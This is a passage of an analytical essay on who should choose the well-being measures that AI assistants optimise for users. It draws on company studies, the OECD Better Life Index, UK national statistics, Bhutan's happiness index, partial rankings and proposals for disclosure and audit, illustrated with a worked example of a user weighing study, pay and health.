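It might be reasonable to count what a user can do with Claude's help among her abilities. In Sen's example, we say that a woman with a bicycle can cycle to work, though she couldn't without the bicycle. But she owns the bicycle, whereas a user's access to Claude depends on a subscription and on the company's future decisions. Skills that depend on the assistant should count if we want to know what the user can do this week, but not if we want to know how well she would cope without it. A company that sells the assistant has an obvious interest in measuring the first.

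The wording of the questions matters too. The largest decline was on the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Anthropic interprets this as a slower sense of progress, not a loss of ability. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026), a commentary, accepts this reading but does not find it reassuring, because at twenty, feeling that one has stopped growing is almost the same as having stopped. They agree on the result but disagree about how much learning matters at that age, which no further survey would settle.

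### What the company put on its list

According to El Comercio's *El impacto de la IA en nuestro bienestar no depende del tiempo*, Anthropic based its three areas on self-determination theory. This psychological theory usually names three things people need to do well: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Two of Anthropic's areas, feeling capable and relationships, correspond closely to competence and relatedness, but the third was self-knowledge rather than autonomy. Anthropic asked separately whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use, and treated the answers as a description of how people used AI.

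This affects the study's main finding, that people who use AI intentionally report higher well-being. The finding is partly true by definition for readers who count being in control of one's life as part of well-being, but it is a real discovery about a possible cause for those who think well-being is only satisfaction or pleasant feeling. It is a clear example of a mixed claim, and readers need to know which definition they hold to judge how surprising it is.

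OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab chose a different list of measures for their joint research, announced in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Half of that research was a trial, described in MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers asked about loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT each day tended to report more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and less contact with others.

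Anthropic, by contrast, found almost no relation between well-being and the time people spent with Claude. Both results may be correct, since the products, users and years were different. People in both studies chose how much to use the system, so neither study shows the effects of heavy use. The lists also differed, so a user who is satisfied, confident and unable to get through a day without her assistant would look healthy on one and troubled on the other.

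### Every target carries values

Operators can reply that they have to aim at something, and that every alternative also involves value judgements. Choosing engagement or ratings does, and even building an assistant that simply does what Ana asks depends on a view about her authority over her own life.

Some of the alternatives are more presumptuous than others. When the assistant follows Ana's instructions, the operator has decided that her choice should count, but she still decides what to choose. When the assistant maximises an index, the operator decides both what should count and what to choose. The operator therefore owes Ana a better justification for using the index than for following her instructions, particularly if the assistant will act on the index when she disagrees.

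The operator has to choose columns, a scale, weights, a formula and a time horizon, but it can make its judgement visible by publishing those choices and the results under a few reasonable alternatives. For Ana, two sentences would be enough: "I put the course first because I counted your studies as heavily as your pay. If pay matters more to you at the moment, cancelling may come first."

Colleges could game a published formula, most users won't read a page of weights, and an operator can't publish weights that exist only implicitly in a trained network. It could still publish the results of tests like the one with several hundred versions of Ana's plans. The risk of gaming is a reason to keep some test questions private, but it hardly justifies hiding from Ana which parts of her life the assistant takes into account.

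Concealment is more serious when the operator has a commercial interest, because every plan in Ana's table ranks first under some respectable rule. An operator that earns a commission from her school can choose the equal-weight average, and one paid by a staffing agency can give income 60% of the weight. Each could pass an audit of its arithmetic and cite people who sincerely support its rule. The fault is in the operator's reason for choosing the rule, which doesn't appear in the calculation.

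The same thing can happen in research without any dishonesty. Suppose a product has no effect on its users, and the company tracks ten unrelated measures of their well-being. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22

A company that picks its headline after seeing the results will therefore have good news to report more than a fifth of the time. Anthropic's study led with the finding that the amount of use hardly matters, and Infobae points out that this suits a company that makes money from use. Infobae also notes that the company published the fall among young users and is preparing a study of young people that will include those who don't use Claude.

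Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research* that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions" and not those of outside researchers. Outsiders can check a published average, but they can't calculate one for a question the company never asked its users. If a company never asks whether people see less of their sisters, its data will contain no evidence that they do.

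## Who should choose the measure, and how?

A company partly decides what counts as well-being when it chooses what to ask its users, for example by never asking about their sisters. It could instead let each user, experts, or the public choose the measure, or it could decline to settle on a single one.

### Letting users set the weights

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has let people choose their own weights since 2011. Its Better Life Index is a website that compares countries on eleven dimensions of well-being, including housing, income, health and safety. Visitors rate how much each dimension matters to them, and the site turns the ratings into weights:

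weight = rating of this dimension ÷ sum of all the ratings

The version that the OECD introduced in 2025 uses ratings from 0 to 10. Someone who rates knowledge and skills 10 and the other ten dimensions 5 each gives knowledge and skills 16.7% of the weight (10 ÷ 60) and each of the others 8.3%.

The best reason to do the same in an assistant is that people differ in ways an operator can't guess. In *What matters the most to people?*, Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018) studied the weights that about 130,000 visitors had shared. Men gave income 0.64 percentage points more weight than women did, and people over 55 gave work-life balance 1.2 points less than people under 25. But sex, age, region and living conditions in the visitor's country together explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in weights, so an operator that knew all of this about Ana would still have almost no idea how much she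 cares about pay.

The averages wouldn't help it much either. Myers (2015) reports in *What is most important for people's well-being?* that health received 10.5% of all the ratings, life satisfaction 10.4% and education 10%, when equal ratings would have given each dimension 9.1%. Opposite priorities cancel out in an average, so these figures don't show that most people care about everything almost equally. Balestra and colleagues also point out that the site never makes visitors choose between dimensions, so people may rate everything highly without realising that only the relative ratings count. The visitors were volunteers, and 59% of them were men, so their averages don't describe the public.

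Every rating in the index starts at 5. Suppose Ana's assistant used the same scale for her three scores, and she changed only the income rating.

| Rating for income | Weight on income | Plan with the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the default) | 0.33 | B: keep the course |
| 7 | 0.41 | C: half the overtime and a slower course |
| 9 | 0.47 | A: cancel the course and work |

Few people could say whether the importance of pay to them is a 7 or a 9. If Ana keeps the default ratings, the assistant recommends plan B, and the operator can describe the result as her own measure. If the operator had set the default for income at 9, the assistant would have recommended plan A, and the operator could have described that result the same way.

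Instead of ratings, the assistant could ask Ana about real exchanges, such as how much extra pay would make up for a lost term. That would make her consider the trade-off, but it's needlessly indirect if she already knows she wants plan A. She could also keep raising the rating for income until plan A scored highest, and the weights would then add nothing to her request.

Adapted wishes are a more serious problem. About 4,000 visitors to the index also reported how satisfied they were with each part of their own lives. For nine of the eleven dimensions (all except income and the environment), people who were relatively satisfied with that part of their life gave it more weight. This could be because people stopped caring about what they lacked, or because they worked at what they cared about and did well at it. We can't distinguish these explanations using the survey.

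If Ana's family taught her that studying was for other people, she might rate education at 2 and leave income and health at 5. Plan A would then score highest, at 0.633, against 0.621 for C and 0.567 for B. This result would seem to confirm her request, but her upbringing would have shaped both the request and the measure.

Users of the index also have less control than it seems. The OECD chose the dimensions and gives the indicators within each one equal weight. Its score for work and job quality averages the employment rate, the gender wage gap and long working hours, so a user who cares only about long hours cannot give them more weight than the other two.

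### Leaving it to experts

Experts can notice things that users can't, such as a gradual loss of skill. A researcher who has followed thousands of people after they left a course knows more than Ana does about what usually happens next. Experts can also look for effects on people who never use the product.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has published a procedure for choosing well-being measures, IEEE 7010-2020. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff and Ayesh, 2020) describes it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI, with guidance for organisations that design, deploy or buy such systems. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) explains its central tool, the well-being impact assessment. Developers analyse internally how their system might affect people, consult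 users and people it affects indirectly, collect data, and repeat the process. They must consider areas such as health, work, culture, community and government. A vehicle developer, for example, might identify air pollution as a possible effect and start measuring it.

For an assistant like Ana's, the assessment should lead the developer to talk to her colleagues. They might mention that the assistant takes every overtime shift before they see it, which the developer would not learn from a survey of satisfied users.

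The standard is a voluntary recommended practice, so developers may not use it. A school or employer buying an assistant could ask the supplier for the completed assessment, including what the people consulted said and what the developer changed as a result.

But an impact assessment only identifies what to monitor, and Ana's assistant also needs to know how much pay makes up for a term of study. Expertise in measurement doesn't settle that, and some experts decline to make such judgments. Balestra and colleagues explain that the OECD's main report on well-being keeps its indicators separate, partly because combining them involves potentially controversial choices. The Better Life Index lets visitors make those choices themselves. If the OECD's statisticians don't want to choose weights for comparing countries, an operator's engineers have little standing to choose them for Ana.

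### Asking the public

A public process gives people some say in the measures they will live with, and it can bring up things that experts overlooked. The UK's national measures of well-being began with a national debate, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) started in November 2010 around the question "What matters to you?" The debate drew over 34,000 responses. The ONS says it used these, further research and advice from a group of experts to choose ten areas of well-being: personal well-being, relationships, health, what people do, where they live, personal finance, education and skills, the economy, governance, and the environment.

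The ONS reviewed the measures in 2022 and 2023. It surveyed the public again and commissioned focus groups with LGBT+, Black and Arab people and others more likely to report low well-being. A general survey might have included too few of them to show what they had in common. The review raised the number of measures from 44 to 60, but the ONS had decided beforehand to keep the ten areas.

The ONS's sixty measures of national well-being turned out to be hard to use. Heys (2026), in *How the ONS is streamlining its approach to national well-being*, explains that the ONS could update perhaps half of them in a given quarter, and nobody knew whether the other half would later show the same pattern. The ONS now updates the full set once a year and publishes seven headline measures every quarter. The original seven were life satisfaction, trust in other people, self-reported health, the share of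 young people not in education or work, GDP per head, trust in government, and greenhouse gas emissions per head.

The public had much less influence on this shorter list. The ONS drew on areas that a group of UN experts recommended, and it needed figures that it could update quickly. None of the seven measures comes from the areas of what people do, where they live or personal finance. GDP per head, which was not among the 60 measures of 2023, is now a headline measure. By September the ONS had also replaced its emissions measure because the quarterly figures had paused, and *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) uses the low-carbon share of energy instead. These decisions are reasonable for a statistics office, and the ONS explained them openly. An operator that wants weekly data on its users would face the same pressure to track whatever is easy to collect.

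In the 1970s Bhutan's king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, held that his country's happiness mattered more than its national product. The constitution of 2008 commits the state to promoting the conditions for happiness, and a government research centre turned the idea into the Gross National Happiness Index. *A Short Guide to Gross National Happiness Index* (Karma Ura, Sabina Alkire, Tshoki Zangmo and Karma Wangdi, 2012) describes how the researchers set the level that counts as sufficient for each indicator. They used international and national standards where these existed and their own judgement where they didn't, and they discussed the results with officials and with people in rural communities. They gave the index's nine areas equal weight.

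One indicator in Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index concerns Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of dress and conduct. The government made the code compulsory in the late 1980s, and by the early 1990s around 100,000 people, most of them Nepali-speaking, had fled or been forced out of the country. The index came later and didn't cause this, but the case shows the main danger of a public measure, which is that a minority may have good reason to reject a value that most of the country sincerely holds. Consulting more people doesn't help the minority if the majority prevails each time.

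AI companies have tried public processes as well. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand people to draft principles for a language model. A model trained on those principles showed less social bias without doing worse on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec where they disagreed with it. But the company kept the final say and turned down some of their proposals as too risky. Laukkonen and colleagues think such exercises should now ask directly about flourishing, including which abilities a model should help its users develop.

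Even a fair vote would produce one set of weights for everyone. Suppose 60% of users give study more weight than pay and 40% do the opposite. A government with one school budget needs a way to settle this disagreement, but an assistant can treat each user differently. A vote would therefore make the minority give up its priorities for no good reason.

### Overlapping consensus

People may be able to agree on a measure without agreeing on what makes life good. John Rawls called it an overlapping consensus when people with different moral or religious outlooks accept the same principles, each for their own reasons. For example, one person may oppose torture because God forbids it and another because it causes suffering.

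Gabriel considers consensus among people with different beliefs a promising way to choose principles for AI that serves people around the world, and suggests human rights as a likely area of agreement. Nussbaum hopes for a similar consensus on her ten central capabilities. She words the list in general terms and doesn't base it on any religious or metaphysical doctrine, so that people can accept it alongside their other beliefs. For example, a Muslim, a socialist and a libertarian could all agree that people should be able to get an education, even if they disagree about who should pay for it.

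An operator could use a consensus of this kind to decide what an assistant should pay attention to. Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that the consensus would be universal, because some political and cultural traditions put collective stability or the authority of institutions ahead of individual liberty. But it could still be useful. If nearly all of an assistant's users want it to notice threats to their health, it can do so, and the others can turn the feature off.

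Agreement on a list gives much less guidance when the items conflict. Ana, her family, her employer and her school can all agree that income, education and health are good for her and still disagree about plan A. People can easily accept "education" as an item because it is so general, but an item that general gives them no way to weigh education against overtime.

Nussbaum replies that when people can't have two central capabilities at once, governments should ask how to change the circumstances so that they no longer have to choose. In *Creating Capabilities* she gives the example of poor families in India who kept children out of school because they needed them to work. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal, which allowed more of these children to attend. Plan C is a small solution of the same kind, since the slower course lets Ana study and still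 work some overtime. An assistant should look for such plans before weighing one good against another. But plan C still leaves Ana a quarter of a point lower on income than plan A, so someone has to judge whether the extra study and better health make up for the difference.

### Ranking only what can be ranked

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen argues that we can often compare two lives without settling exactly how much each good is worth. We can call one option better if it ranks higher under every set of weights we consider reasonable. If the order depends on which of those weights we use, we leave the two unranked, which gives us a partial ranking.

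Suppose the assistant accepts any weights for Ana's three scores as long as each is between 0.25 and 0.40 and they add up to 1. To compare plans C and A, multiply the difference between them in each column by its weight:

C − A = 0.30 × (weight on education) + 0.10 × (weight on health) − 0.25 × (weight on income)

Plan C does worst in this comparison when income has the most weight it can have, 0.40, and education the least, 0.25, which leaves 0.35 for health. Even then, the difference is

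0.075 + 0.035 − 0.100 = 0.010

so plan C beats plan A on every weighting in the range. The two plans have the same health score in the comparison between B and C, which leaves

B − C = 0.30 × (weight on education) − 0.25 × (weight on income)

This can be positive or negative, as the table shows.

| Weights on income, education and health | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.610 | 0.595 | 0.620 |
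| One third each | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.617 |
| 0.25, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.520 | 0.670 | 0.613 |

The order of plans A and B also changes, so the only comparison that holds throughout is that C is better than A. The assistant could tell Ana: "On pay, study and health, half the overtime with a slower course is better than cancelling, unless pay matters much more to you than the other two. Whether it's better than keeping your course as it is depends on how you weigh study against pay." This is more useful than refusing to compare the plans, and the assistant claims less than it would by giving a single score.

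The range of weights the operator allows is a judgement too. If the operator let a weight go up to 0.45, then weights of 0.45 on income, 0.25 on education and 0.30 on health would put plan A ahead of plan C, by 0.630 to 0.623, and the assistant could no longer rank the two. If each weight could be anything from 0 to 1, no plan would beat another on every weighting. A narrower range lets the assistant rank more plans, but the rankings then depend more on the operator's opinion.

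Ana may still choose plan A, perhaps because she is behind on her rent or wants the money for her brother. The partial ranking gives her a reason to consider plan C, but it doesn't justify anyone else overruling her.

The usual objection to partial rankings is that an assistant has to act even when the ranking doesn't order its options. It can resolve some of these cases by finding out more, for example whether the slower course leads to the same qualification. For the rest, the operator needs a rule, and the obvious one is to let the user decide. If an operator refuses to set any measure and adopts no such rule, the trained model's unwritten standards will still favour one plan or another.

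### Many authorities instead of one

Laukkonen and colleagues want to spread the authority to define flourishing across many institutions, an arrangement they call polycentric. They argue that what makes a life good depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs, so a central attempt to define it "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". They contrast their proposal with the approach in China, where the law requires generative AI to follow values set by the Communist Party.

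"Inevitably" seems too strong. For fifteen years, the ONS has published a central list of what matters to people in the UK without making anyone live by it. A central definition becomes dangerous when a system acts on it and people can't easily refuse.

Under one proposal, AI companies would build general models that other organisations could adapt. Communities and professional bodies would draw up their own values, and would have the right to break away and start a different version. Users would choose among competing packages. A parent, for example, might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Governments would set broad goals and license independent auditors to check whether a model follows the values advertised for its package.

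They also discuss three ways, set out by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues in 2024, for a single model to handle disagreement. The model can present the full range of defensible answers, let users steer it towards a particular outlook, or give answers in the same proportions as a population does. For Ana, the first would mean explaining the case for both B and C, and the second would mean advising her by values she had picked. The third makes little sense for personal advice, because Ana would get plan A on some days and plan B on others, depending on how other people vote.

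Competition would limit the damage from one operator's mistake, which is an advantage over having one default for a billion people. But Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that few of these institutions have operated at scale. A market for values could also reward flattery, as a market for attention does.

Communities also contain people who disagree with them. If Ana's family or congregation chose the package, it might include the belief that studying is for other people, and the community's right to leave a larger system wouldn't help her. She needs her own right to switch without asking the people who chose the package. Laukkonen and colleagues say both individuals and communities should decide what a system pursues. When the two conflict over an adult's own life, the individual should have priority, because otherwise the proposal only moves the power to impose a measure from a company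 to the person's family or community.

### What an operator would have to disclose

Whoever chooses the measure, users and auditors need to be able to find out what it is and whether the assistant follows it.

| What to disclose | What Ana could check | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator means by well-being, and who decided | Whether it omits something she cares about | Whether the people consulted resemble the users |
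| Indicators, data sources, scales, cutoffs, default weights and time horizon | Whether her scores are right, and what happens if she changes the weights | Whether the published rule produces the advice that users get |
| Whether the measure can lead the assistant to inform, warn, delay or refuse | Whether the assistant did more than she had agreed to | How often it did each of these, and to whom |
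| What the developers trained the model to raise | Very little | Whether the training goal matches the published one |
| Every change to the measure, with its date | Why the advice is different from last month's | Whether results from before and after are comparable |
| Payments from schools, employers and other interested parties | Who profits from the advice | Whether the advice favours those who pay |
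| How users fared later, including those who left | How people in her position got on | Whether the operator picked its outcomes before it saw the results |

Public statistics show that much of this is practical. The OECD publishes the formulas behind the Better Life Index, states that about 8% of the data are estimates, and warns against comparing one version with another. The ONS explained why it replaced its measure of emissions. But neither acts for individuals, and an operator whose system does would also have to keep a record of each decision. Ana's record might show that she asked to cancel at 6.40 in the evening, that the assistant took her health score from her watch, and that it held the message until she replied. She could then point out that the score was unreliable because her watch had been in a drawer all week.

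A table of weights is useful to an auditor only if the auditor can test the assistant. Suppose an operator states that its assistant gives income, education and health equal weight. The auditor could invent a user who has Ana's scores and hasn't said what she wants, then ask the assistant to rank the plans. Equal weights favour plan B, so if the assistant puts plan A first, something is wrong. The auditor could then repeat the test with a school that pays the operator a commission and one that doesn't, to see whether the order changes.

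Testing with invented users also protects privacy, since the auditor doesn't have to read anyone's messages, but it can't show what happened to real people after they took the advice. To find that out, the auditor needs follow-up data from users who have agreed to share it, and enough information about everyone else to tell whether the people who agreed are unusual. The operator should not be able to choose which records the auditor sees or stop the auditor from publishing the results. If the operator pays the auditor, as companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, someone else should appoint the auditor.
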